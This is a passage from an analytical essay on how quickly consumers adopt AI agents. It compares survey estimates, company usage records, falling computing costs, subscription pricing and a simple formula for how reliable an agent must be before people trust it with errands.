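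Adoption has sped up mostly in the later part of the curve. Epoch AI's trend line for the time taken to reach 10% of households slopes slightly upward, so on this evidence the early stage is about as slow as ever. Going from 10% to 70% took more than thirty years for a technology introduced in 1900, while the extended trend lines imply five years for one introduced in 2022. In an earlier study of sales takeoffs, Golder and Tellis found a much shorter early wait for products launched after the Second World War. They looked at more products, so their evidence on the early years is probably better.

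By most measures, agents are still in those early years, so the long-run trend is less useful for forecasting them than it appears. A straight line is also unreliable far beyond its data. The line for 70% reaches zero later this century, which would implausibly put a new technology in most homes on the day it appeared.

Epoch AI kept only technologies that passed all four thresholds by 2005. This excludes products that stalled, as well as the internet, which had not yet reached 70%. The researchers acknowledge this bias and say it doesn't substantially change their conclusion. Wagener (2025) goes further in *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*, written for a trade group of technology companies, claiming that each general-purpose technology has spread faster than the one before and that generative AI is the fastest of all.

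### Does AI's lead survive a stricter comparison?

How much faster AI has spread than earlier technologies depends heavily on the starting dates chosen. Epoch AI considered dating AI from GPT-3, a 2020 model that led to ChatGPT, and found that the extra two years didn't change the result. The internet's starting date is just as debatable. PYMNTS's *Study Finds Americans Make AI a Daily Habit at Record Speed* reports that 1.2% of Americans were online in 1991 and 49% in 2001, so the internet took ten years to reach roughly half the population from 1991, or about six from 1995. Generative AI took under three years from ChatGPT, or about five from GPT-3. With the early date for AI and the late one for the internet, AI's lead shrinks to about a year.

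Epoch AI's lines for older technologies count households, while the ChatGPT figures count individuals, which makes AI's spread look slower by comparison. Household figures tend to be higher because a home counts as having a television if anyone in it bought one. Suppose 30% of adults use a chatbot. If one partner's use were unrelated to the other's, 51% of two-adult households would include a user (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Partners do resemble each other, so the real share would be somewhere between 30% and 51%.

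*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses web browsing data to track the share of households that have ever visited ChatGPT and the share of browsing time they spend there. The growth pattern is similar to that in the surveys, but the data cover only websites visited on home computers, so they miss ChatGPT use on phones.

Cost is a more serious problem for the comparison. An IBM PC cost well over a thousand dollars in 1981, while anyone with a phone or computer could try ChatGPT for free. Compared with other free apps, which are a fairer match, ChatGPT was one of a few that started very fast. It had 100 million users about two months after its release, far sooner than Instagram or Spotify, but Epoch AI suggests that the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads may have grown as quickly.

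Trying a free chatbot takes little commitment, so how much people use it matters more than it did for the PC. In the Stanford monitor, nearly 90% of people who use generative AI do so every week, but only about a quarter, or about 15% of working-age adults, use it every day.

The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimates that AI assisted between 1% and 7% of all work hours in late 2024. The range is wide because people reported their hours in broad bands. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, workers' own estimates of the time AI saved them rose from 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later.

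The economists describe adoption at work as widespread but shallow. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations. But the economists also asked about particular tasks, such as preparing a research report. Among workers who do a given task, the share using AI for it exceeded half in fewer than 3% of tasks and never exceeded 70%.

The occupations relevant to Varian's rule are at opposite ends of this survey. AI use is near or above 80% among personal financial advisers and chief executives, but 16.8% among medical secretaries and administrative assistants and 7.6% among receptionists. Managers had already taken over their own typing and diaries, and they now seem to be ahead of their secretaries in using AI. The researchers cite privacy rules as one reason for low use among medical secretaries.

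These comparisons are all American, and AI use varies more between countries than within the United States. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people worldwide use leading AI systems each week. More than half of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Relative to its working-age population, Israel used Claude seven times as much as the world average, and Nigeria a fifth as much. Worldwide, a free chatbot has so far followed the older pattern of spreading first in rich places.

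### Why surveys of AI use disagree

Surveys taken within a few months of each other can differ by 20 percentage points. S&P Global (2025) found that 46% of American adults with internet access had used a generative AI tool in late 2025, months after the economists measured 54.6%. In May 2026, the economists found 62%, while PPC Land reported a survey in which 65% of adults had used AI in the past week alone. That survey, described in SSRS's *AI Usage in America May 2026* (2026), had about 1,000 respondents and tracks chatbots by name, which may remind people of tools they would otherwise forget.

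Question wording explains much of the difference between adoption estimates. The economists ask employed people whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside their job, and count anyone who answers yes to either as a user, however rarely they use it. Respondents have to recognise what they use as generative AI, and the Stanford monitor warns that people may not think of autocomplete or a spelling checker that way.

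AI adoption is even harder to measure among firms. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three sources. According to TechInformed's summary, about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work that November, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be true because large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people. The Federal Reserve also notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, so some of the later growth in the Bureau's figures may come from the new wording.

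Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that surveys of workers put the United States ahead of Europe in AI adoption, while surveys of firms put Europe ahead.

Surveys of AI use at work have also started to diverge. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports a February 2026 Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, in which 50% used AI at work and 13% used it daily. The economists' figure a few months later was close, at 45%. But work use fell in a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, which the Stanford monitor also tracks. Since only one of the three surveys shows a fall, its sample or wording is a more likely cause than workers giving up on AI.

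### Do 8% or 68% of Americans use agents?

Surveys of agents disagree far more. A June 2026 survey of 7,675 American adults found that 8% used "agentic AI". The public relations firm Channel V Media published it in October (Rijo, 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*). In November, the fraud-prevention company SEON published a survey of 2,026 adults in which 68% used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*).

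Real growth cannot explain that difference, because about 160 million more American adults would have had to start using agents in under five months. Both surveys are meant to represent the adult population, so it is more likely that people understood the questions differently.

SEON's figure is almost certainly a count of chatbot users. In May 2026, 65% of Americans had used any AI platform in the past week. If 68% were using agents every week by November, nearly everyone who used AI would have been using it to carry out tasks. That is hard to believe given the rest of SEON's survey. Only 34% would share their calendar with an agent, so at least half of the supposed weekly users would not. Only 38% would share their location, and 15% would share financial information.

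The published 8% figure is also uncertain. Channel V Media has not disclosed how it defined an agent, and its email to journalists gave the figure as 7%. The survey also found less chatbot use than others did. Between 42% and 47% of Gen Z, Millennials and Gen X said they used generative AI, while the economists found 62% among people of roughly the same ages a month earlier. If the survey undercounted agent users to the same degree, the true figure would be about 11%.

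Both sponsors have a business interest in making agents seem important, which is a reason for caution. Channel V Media sells help with how brands appear in AI answers, and SEON sells tools for telling a customer's agent from a criminal's. The low figure is somewhat more credible because Channel V Media published it even though a higher one would have suited it better. The company's headline figure, the 40% of adults who would let an agent do at least one task, measures willingness.

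People's confusion about agents affects any survey that asks about them. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), researchers gave AI agents to people who had never used one. Many were unsure what the agents could do or what they themselves should do while one was working. Someone this unsure can easily call ChatGPT an agent, or fail to notice that a shopping app has started using one.

Neutral pollsters' long-running questions don't separate agents from other AI. Gallup asks employees whether they use AI at work, and Pew Research Center asks whether people have used ChatGPT, which 34% of adults had by 2025. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can connect to, also notes that there is little evidence on how common action-taking agents are. A better survey question would ask whether an AI system had done a specific thing on the person's behalf in the past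 week, such as sending an email or paying for something.

### What companies' records show

Companies can see how people use their agents, so their records don't depend on how a survey defines an agent. But the records cover only a company's own customers, and the company decides what to publish.

The largest study of a consumer agent covers Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity with an agent that can click, type and buy on websites. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, analysed hundreds of millions of requests that desktop users made between 9 July and 22 October 2025. The researchers all worked at Perplexity except one, who was at Harvard. They counted a request as agentic if the software took several steps and acted on the outside world for the user.

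At first, only subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list could use Comet. Perplexity later gave access to its $20 subscribers and students, then opened Comet to everyone on 2 October. About 60% of the people who used the agent during the study first used it in the three weeks after that.

Users in the first group were twice as likely to try the agent as those who joined after the general release, and on average made nine times as many agentic requests. Part of this gap is probably because the first group had fifteen weeks to make requests, while the last had three at most. If the researchers counted total requests, the daily rate differed by less than a factor of two. The first group also had more time to try the agent, but the difference in how many tried it still fits the usual pattern in which enthusiasts arrive first.

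People used Comet's agent mainly for things a chatbot could nearly do. The most common task was help with schoolwork exercises, at 9% of requests, followed by summarising research and editing documents at 7% each and searching for products at 6%. All shopping made up 10% of requests, so purchases must have been a small share. More than half of the requests were for personal purposes, which makes Comet a better guide to household use than any coding tool.

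The researchers also found that people tended to stay with the same subject from one request to the next, but this does not show how many were still using the agent after a month. Retention, the share of users who stay, would be better evidence of how agents are spreading than the number of new accounts, and public figures for consumer agents are scarce. Low retention is a concern because many people tried older substitutes, such as the Indian portfolio tool or shopping through Alexa, once and never again.

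OpenAI's records allow a direct comparison between its chatbot, ChatGPT, and its agent, Codex. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as a tool for programmers, and it now also drafts documents and analyses data. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) took people who had used either product over 28 days and compared the share who used Codex with Codex's share of output, measured in *tokens*, the small units of text that AI models generate.

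| Group | Share using Codex | Codex's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People at organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

Under 1% of people with personal accounts used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of those accounts' output. The average Codex user therefore got at least twenty times as much text from Codex as the average person got from ChatGPT. This ratio exaggerates the difference in useful work, because an agent generates a lot of text while checking files and running commands. Still, it shows that the number of users can be a poor measure of how much work people hand over.

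From this small base, Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and use grew faster among non-developers. The share of individual Codex users who had given it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The researchers were all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and OpenAI wants to sell Codex, but the figure of under 1% does not flatter the product.

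Nearly all of OpenAI's staff use Codex, but they face almost no barriers to adoption. They pay nothing for it, know how it works and have an employer that wants them to use it. We can't forecast household adoption from their usage, since most households have far less computer work to hand over.

The records also show why it is hard to define agent use in surveys. In one week of June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT exchanges used an outside tool, such as a web search, while nearly 40% of Codex exchanges used none. Someone who asks ChatGPT to look something up online has, in a weak sense, used a system that takes actions, but has not let it do anything that matters outside the conversation.

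Anthropic's records show a similar shift within chatbots. Appel and colleagues sorted conversations with Claude by how people worked with it. In late 2024, people handed over a complete task with little back-and-forth in 27% of conversations, and by August 2025 this had risen to 39%. The researchers used a newer model to sort the August conversations, but they still found a clear rise when they repeated the analysis with the older one. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude automated tasks more often, in 77% of uses. These are still mostly requests for text or code, and the person decides what to do with the result.

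Agents have spread furthest in coding, and programmers leave public traces of the tools they use. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses agent setup files on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to estimate which occupations use agents. Better-paid occupations tended to adopt agents more, which loosely fits the Varian Rule, but the link between pay and adoption weakened once the researchers accounted for whether current AI tools could do an occupation's work. Occupations requiring a master's degree or higher also adopted agents less than those requiring a bachelor's degree.

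The fastest-growing consumer agent is probably Meta's Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in about six weeks (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is about 3% of adults in the two countries. An average product on the Bass curve takes a year to reach 3% of its eventual market. But a free account takes only a few minutes to set up, and the figure includes people who looked around once and left.

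### Which figures measure delegation?

The figures above measure different levels of use, from trying a tool to handing over work to it. The table sorts them by the highest level each one is evidence for.

| Figure | What it counts | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 62% of working-age adults use generative AI | Any use, however rare | Trial or light use of chatbots |
| 68% of adults use an agent weekly | Whatever people call an agent | Regular use, mostly of chatbots |
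| 8% of adults use agentic AI | People who recognise the term | Unclear mix of trial and delegation |
| 10 million Muse accounts | Sign-ups | Trial of an agent |
| Under 1% of personal accounts used Codex | At least one use in 28 days | Recent use of one agent |
| 39% of Claude conversations hand over a whole task | Requests for finished text or code | Delegation of writing, with no outside action |
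| Comet's agentic requests | Multi-step actions on websites | Delegation, mostly of low-stakes tasks |
| Codex's 16.5% of output | Amount of text generated | Intensity of delegation, mainly coding |

None of these figures measures how many households regularly let an agent spend money or deal with other people for them, the closest equivalent to employing an assistant. That number is probably small, because few requests to Comet involved buying anything.

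Agents can still be compared roughly with chatbots at the same age. If general-purpose agents date from the spring of 2025, when Codex appeared, they were about fourteen months old at the June 2026 survey. Chatbots were about that age in early 2024, when S&P Global found that 24% of adults with internet access had used a generative AI tool. Agents had reached 8%, or 11% after correcting for undercounting, so they were spreading between a third and half as fast as chatbots had.

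That would still be far ahead of Epoch AI's historical trend, in which the first 10% takes eight years. But if most of those 8% had only tried an agent, and regular use was closer to 1% or 2%, agents would look much more like an ordinary new product in its first year or two. Researchers could distinguish these cases by surveying the same people about specific actions twice, six months apart.

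## Is price what holds agents back?

The Varian Rule assumes that a service reaches poorer people once it becomes cheap enough for them. Consumer agents already meet that condition for most people. Meta offers Muse accounts to anyone for free, and since 2 December 2026 OpenAI has included its own agents, called Dots, in a ChatGPT subscription that costs $20 a month. Price is a bigger problem for the companies than for their customers, because the companies must pay for the computing that each errand uses.

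### An agent's fee and a secretary's wage

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for American secretaries and administrative assistants at about $47,500 a year in May 2024, or roughly $23 an hour. The $20 monthly plan costs as much as about 53 minutes of a secretary's time, so the agent is cheaper if it does an hour's worth of useful work a month.

Most households do their own errands, so they would compare a $20 monthly fee with the value of their own time. Someone earning the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour would have to save nearly three hours a month to cover it, and time spent checking the agent's work reduces the saving. Agents can also save money directly. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot notices, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts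 a refund request once the user approves. That refund would pay for 15 months of the subscription, but most people rarely buy a television.

### What one errand costs to compute

People who pay a flat subscription don't see what each errand costs. OpenAI's *LifeVal*, a test published in November 2026, gives a rough idea. It has 169 everyday tasks, such as finding childcare or filling in government paperwork. OpenAI chose them using surveys of how people spend their days and a new survey asking 3,995 people where they would want an assistant's help.

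Park (2026) extracted the numbers behind OpenAI's charts for a post on a Korean developers' forum, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*. At the highest setting, which lets a model work longest, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.5% on LifeVal, a benchmark of everyday tasks, at an estimated $20.04 per attempt. The older GPT-5.6 scored 82.6% for $9.65.

At list prices, the computing for one attempt by Astra at that setting therefore costs as much as a month of the $20 plan, or 53 minutes of a secretary's time. If an application for food aid takes a person two hours, the agent is much cheaper, but it costs more than a person for a grocery order that takes ten minutes. These are high estimates, because lower settings cost less and OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices. The 82.5% score may not be the share of errands completed, because OpenAI has not published its scoring method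 and an attempt might earn partial credit.

Newer models have brought the cost down. In *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Forlini (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as Astra on the more challenging everyday tasks. If that ratio held at the highest setting, an attempt would cost about $2.90. Someone who gave an agent two errands a week would still use about $25 of computing a month, more than the subscription price.

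### How fast the price of ability is falling

The median list price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). That is roughly a fourfold fall each year, without adjusting for improvements in the models. Estimates that adjust for quality vary widely, depending largely on what researchers hold fixed.

One method is to pick a test score and track the price of the cheapest model that can reach it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Price of Progress* and found that the price fell five- to tenfold a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall at thirteenfold a year. Its earlier estimates, in *LLM inference price trends*, ranged from ninefold to 900-fold depending on the test and the score. Gundlach and colleagues think those earlier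 estimates were too high, partly because they used the price per token, and newer models use more tokens to answer the same question.

The other method builds a price index for the whole market, much as statisticians do for computers. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 list prices with test scores and estimated that the price per token at a given level of ability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of about 10% to 59%. The data did not show a clear fall in the price of a completed task, but Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, so this doesn't contradict Epoch AI. A similar index in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which gives more weight to heavily used models, fell 71% a year.

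These differences have a large effect on forecasts. Suppose an enthusiast spends $30,000 a year on a personal agent, consistent with the tens of thousands of dollars Semafor reports. The table shows how long the price of that agent would take to fall to $240 a year, the price of the $20-a-month plan.

| Annual fall in price | Cost after two years | Years to reach $240 |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $180 | 1.9 |
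| 10-fold | $300 | 2.1 |
| 5-fold | $1,200 | 3.0 |
| 71% | $2,500 | 3.9 |
| 40% | $10,800 | 9.5 |

Nguyen, the enthusiast whose AI writes his agenda, expects that he won't stand out in a year or two. That is about right at the fastest rate, but at the slowest the wait is close to the ten years in Varian's 2011 rule. The faster estimates probably fit ordinary errands better, because to order groceries a household needs only the cheapest model that can do it reliably.

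### Why the bill can still rise

The computing cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price falls 71% while the agent uses ten times as many tokens, the cost of a $1 task rises to $2.90. Agents use many more tokens than chatbots because they read web pages, click, check the result and try again. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models on their tests rose three- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of achieving any given score fell.

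Companies can also charge more for a new model. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra's list price per token was 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra and GPT-5.6 had nearly the same score on LifeVal.

Agents can cost more to run without becoming less competitive with people. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks*, an Alignment Forum post, gives two reasons the cost may rise. An agent may be doing bigger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be using more computing for each hour of human work it replaces. Only the second makes it less competitive. A LessWrong post, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, finds that the increase comes mostly from bigger tasks. It looks at tasks that AI models complete about half the time, and puts the computing cost at roughly 3% of what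 a person would cost.

That figure comes from tests by the evaluator METR, mostly on software tasks. If a programmer costs $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60, about a sixth of a secretary's hourly wage. But half the attempts fail, which roughly doubles the cost of each success, and someone has to notice the failures. OpenAI's *From Capability to Utility* similarly warns that a cheap model can cost more than an expensive one if it needs several attempts or a lot of correction.

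The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the growing amount of computing AI uses each time it runs will impose lasting costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that these costs can be significant at first but are unlikely to persist, because the price of a given ability falls so quickly. For simple errands, events since September favour Epoch AI. Ord's concern applies better to people who always want the best agent available, since they tend to spend the savings on more computing. Nguyen runs several companies' models repeatedly, sometimes in parallel, and pays for every token. The extra runs improve reliability, so even if everyone has an agent, richer people may have one that makes fewer mistakes.

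Other buyers also spend much of the saving on better models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that the average price customers paid per token fell only 17% a year, while the price for a fixed level of ability fell 71%.

### From $100 to $20 in nine weeks

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026 for Business Premium customers and subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. Each Dot has its own cloud computer. In early November Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, said that a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). OpenAI then began sending some tasks to a smaller model and tested Dots with some subscribers to the $20 Plus plan (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On 2 December it added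 Dots to Plus at no extra charge.

The lowest price of a Dot fell by 80% in about nine weeks. On Varian's faster timetable, a luxury takes five years to reach the middle class. Post-war household goods also got cheaper much more slowly, taking about six years on average to lose 37% of their launch price.

The Dots launch is an imperfect test of whether richer people adopt agents first, though. Many middle-income households could pay $100 a month for something they really wanted, so OpenAI's plans sort people by enthusiasm as well as by income. The company described its Pro subscribers as "really eager early adopters". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the limited launch was also meant to show how people would use the product. Meta had released Muse, a free agent of the same kind, three weeks before Dots, which cost $100 a month.

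In Muse's first six weeks, about 97% of adults in the United States and Canada did not open a free account. Some had not heard of it, and others will join later, but price can't explain why they didn't sign up. Most investors also ignored robo-advisers despite the lower fee. If price was holding agents back, the number of people using Dots every week should rise sharply in early 2027. The number of subscribers with access to one would not tell us much.

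### Who pays for a cheap agent?

Karpf made his objection before any of these products existed. He expected agents to become "a bespoke, luxury good" unless companies found a way to subsidise them, for instance by selling users' data.

The $20 plan counts against the luxury-good prediction, but Karpf could reply that the price doesn't yet cover the cost. Grok Bot, an agent that SpaceX launched in August, had 800,000 paid weekly users by October, twice as many as in September. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, then wrote that the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue". He was answering a customer whose usage allowance had run out four days early. Under a flat fee, the customers who find an agent most useful also cost the most to serve.

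Meta says that Muse is expensive to run too, and expects to make it ten times more efficient within a year. That would match the faster estimates of falling prices, so the goal is ambitious but not absurd. Forlini cites a report in The Information that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. Investors may therefore be partly subsidizing today's low prices, as they did Uber's fares in the 2010s. But the cost of computing for a given errand is falling quickly, while Uber still had to pay a driver for every trip.

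Commissions are another way to pay for agents. When OpenAI introduced shopping inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a small fee on each sale. To replace a $20 subscription with a 2% commission, a user would have to buy $1,000 of goods a month through the agent, and records suggest that people rarely use agents to buy things. A company that depends on subscriptions has good reason to build an agent that claims $300 back from a shop, but a company that earns its money from shops has less. Karpf's warning about digital "sales associates" therefore applies better to agents funded by sellers than to those funded by their users.

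### Paying with data

In *Facebook isn’t a charity. The poor will pay by surrendering their data*, Morozov objects that it is unfair for poorer people to get free digital assistants in exchange for personal data, while rich people can pay human assistants who don't keep copies of their letters to sell. He argues that the poorer users lose twice, first by giving up their data for fairly trivial services, and again when companies use it to shape what they see and are offered.

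The first part of this doesn't fit the agents of 2026, because people who pay also hand over their data. A Dot remembers past conversations and learns its owner's preferences. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, thinks it probably collects immense amounts of data in doing so, even though it first went to people paying at least $100 a month. Nguyen, who pays far more than that, gave his assistant his calendars, call logs and location history, and it listens to his conversations with his children. An agent needs this kind of access to do its job, whatever its owner pays.

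Morozov's second point, about what companies do with the data, has held up better. When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, it put them on the free plan and its cheapest paid plan but not on Plus or Pro. Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising, so it has an obvious way to make money from a free agent that knows what its users plan to buy. People who can't spare $20 a month may well get an agent as quickly as everyone else, but advertisers are more likely to pay for it.

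## At what point do people let a machine act for them?

Few people let an agent run their errands, and price alone can't explain why. Many may doubt that the agent will get things right. The *trust threshold* is how reliable a machine must be before a person will let it act without checking each of its steps. It varies by task, because a wrong restaurant booking does far less harm than a bad car purchase.

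### The cost of a mistake

Suppose an agent completes a task correctly with probability p. Each success saves its user b dollars' worth of time and trouble, and each failure costs L dollars. On average, handing over the task is worth:

p × b − (1 − p) × L

This is positive whenever p is greater than L / (b + L), which is the threshold in its simplest form.

Having an agent book a table might save someone $5 of time, while a booking for the wrong night might cost $20 in spoiled plans. Using the agent is then worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 20 / 25, or 80%, of the time. Having it buy a car might save $200 of time and haggling, but a bad choice could easily cost $5,000, so the threshold is 5,000 / 5,200, or about 96%. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten would save its user an average of $2.50 per booking but lose them $320 per car.

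The dollar amounts are invented, and the thresholds are sensitive to them. If an app already lets someone reserve a table in a few taps, an agent saves perhaps $1, and the threshold for a booking rises to 95%. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains. If losing a dollar feels twice as bad as gaining one feels good, the original thresholds rise to 89% and 98%.

Companies can lower the threshold without making the agent better. A refund or an undo button reduces L. Having the user approve the agent's choice before it goes through catches some errors but takes time. If a check costs c and catches a share k of errors, the threshold becomes ((1 − k) × L + c) / (b + (1 − k) × L). The table uses assumed checking costs of $1 for a booking and $20 for a car.

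| Protection | Booking a table | Buying a car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 96% |
| Refund of half the loss | 67% | 93% |
| Approval step that catches nine errors in ten | 43% | 74% |
| Undo button that leaves a tenth of the loss | 29% | 71% |

Being able to approve an agent's actions makes it useful much sooner, but also gives people a reason to keep approving them. Skipping the check saves its cost, c, but lets through the errors it would have caught, so it makes sense only when (1 − p) × k × L is less than c. With these figures, the agent must be 94% reliable for bookings and 99.6% for cars. Someone could sensibly start using an agent for bookings when it gets half of them right, then keep approving each one for years while it improves.

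Users also have to find out what p is. An agent would need to make 14 correct bookings in a row before a user could be 95% confident that it was more than 80% reliable. Showing that it was reliable enough to buy a car would take 77 correct purchases in a row. People don't buy that many cars, so they would have to rely on a guarantee or on other people's experience. They can learn to trust an agent for themselves on frequent, cheap errands.

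### What people say they would hand over

In surveys, people become less willing to delegate as the stakes rise, but less sharply than the formula implies. In the Channel V Media survey that Rijo describes, 12% of American adults would let an agent book a restaurant, 11% would let it buy groceries and 10% would let it manage a smart home. Only 6% would let AI teach their children, and 5% would let an agent buy a car. If everyone used the dollar figures above and thought agents were 90% reliable, the formula predicts that everyone would delegate the booking and nobody would delegate the car.

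Differences in what people stand to gain and lose explain some of this. The 12% for restaurants is still surprisingly low for a task where mistakes do little harm. But many people rarely book a table, and others already find it easy, so fear of errors may have little to do with it. Channel V Media stands to gain business if companies believe that agents will soon choose between brands, so it had no reason to make the figure look small.

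The largest survey covers 25,590 people in 16 countries. Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to my AI agent*, asked about increasing amounts of freedom:

| What the agent would do | Share who would accept it |
|---|---|
| Carry out a specific instruction, such as returning shoes | 74% |
| Choose a purchase, which the person then approves | 32% |
| Choose and buy within set limits, without approval | 9% |

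Only 9% of people would let an agent buy without their approval, less than a third of those who would let one choose for them. Accenture, the consultancy behind the survey, advises brands on preparing for shopping agents, so it would probably have welcomed a higher number. Its headline finding is that 74% would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. That is hard to reconcile with the 9%, unless most people also wouldn't let their best friend buy things without their approval.

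The kind of purchase mattered less than how much freedom the agent had. For recurring services such as insurance and phone contracts, 12.5% would let an agent buy without their approval, compared with 7% to 9% for groceries, snacks, fashion and travel. Wright and colleagues think people hold on to choices that have personal meaning, even easy ones. One interviewee in Hong Kong would let an agent buy detergent and plane tickets, but wanted to pick the hotel room and the airline seat. For someone who enjoys choosing a hotel, b is negative, and no level of reliability would make delegation worthwhile.

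People are more nervous about letting an agent spend their money than about giving it most other errands. SEON, which sells fraud prevention, found that 50% of American adults were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card to buy something they had asked for. Bacudo reports that discomfort ranged from 34% among Millennials to 65% among Boomers. When SEON asked what would increase their trust, 50% chose human support if something went wrong and 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes. Both would reduce L. But 23% said nothing would increase their trust, so better refund policies would not win over everyone.

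Wharton (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's business school, goes further in a guide for companies, stating that agents now work and that the main barriers are psychological. It reports that worries about control carried 26% of the weight in decisions to adopt AI, and that giving an agent a name can raise adoption by up to 20%. A name doesn't make an agent more reliable, so the formula can't easily explain this effect. But calling the barriers psychological goes too far for expensive tasks, because a person who refuses to let a 90% reliable agent buy a car is judging the risk correctly.

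### Do people hold machines to a higher standard?

In the best-known experiments, people chose not to rely on a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even when it made fewer than they did. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and estimated how well past students had done. They could earn up to $10, and chose whether their own estimates or a statistical model's would determine the payment.

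Before choosing, one group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. A second group made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. This was a mistake, because human forecasts in this task had 15% to 29% more error than the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

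The published test statistics give rough effect sizes on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The link between seeing both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model was about 0.38 in the first study. It was 0.23 when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. In two studies about airline traffic, where people made nearly twice as much error as the model, it was only 0.12 and 0.15. Seeing the forecasts may therefore put people off the model less when it is much more accurate than they are, but the airline studies also recruited online workers instead of people in a university lab.

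People seem to lose confidence in a machine after it errs partly because they expected too much of it. In one airline study, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank 30 of the 50 American states exactly right by passenger numbers, but it got only six right. Participants also believed that humans were better at learning from their mistakes, which may be why a person's error reduced confidence less than a machine's did.

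Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

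weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people estimating someone's weight moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward an algorithm's advice and 30% of the way toward other people's advice, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. If the advice was 163 pounds, someone who first guessed 150 would move to about 156 if it came from an algorithm and 154 if it came from other people. People also relied more on algorithms when predicting song rankings and romantic attraction. In another experiment, 75% of those given the choice preferred an algorithm's advice to another participant's. When 119 researchers predicted the results of the attraction experiment, on average they expected people to favour human advice.

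The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also tended to choose the model if they had not seen it perform. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm was weaker when people compared it with their own judgement. It was also weaker among national security professionals, whose forecasts were less accurate as a result. Most households would compare an agent with doing the errand themselves and would notice if it booked the wrong night, and both of these make rejection more likely.

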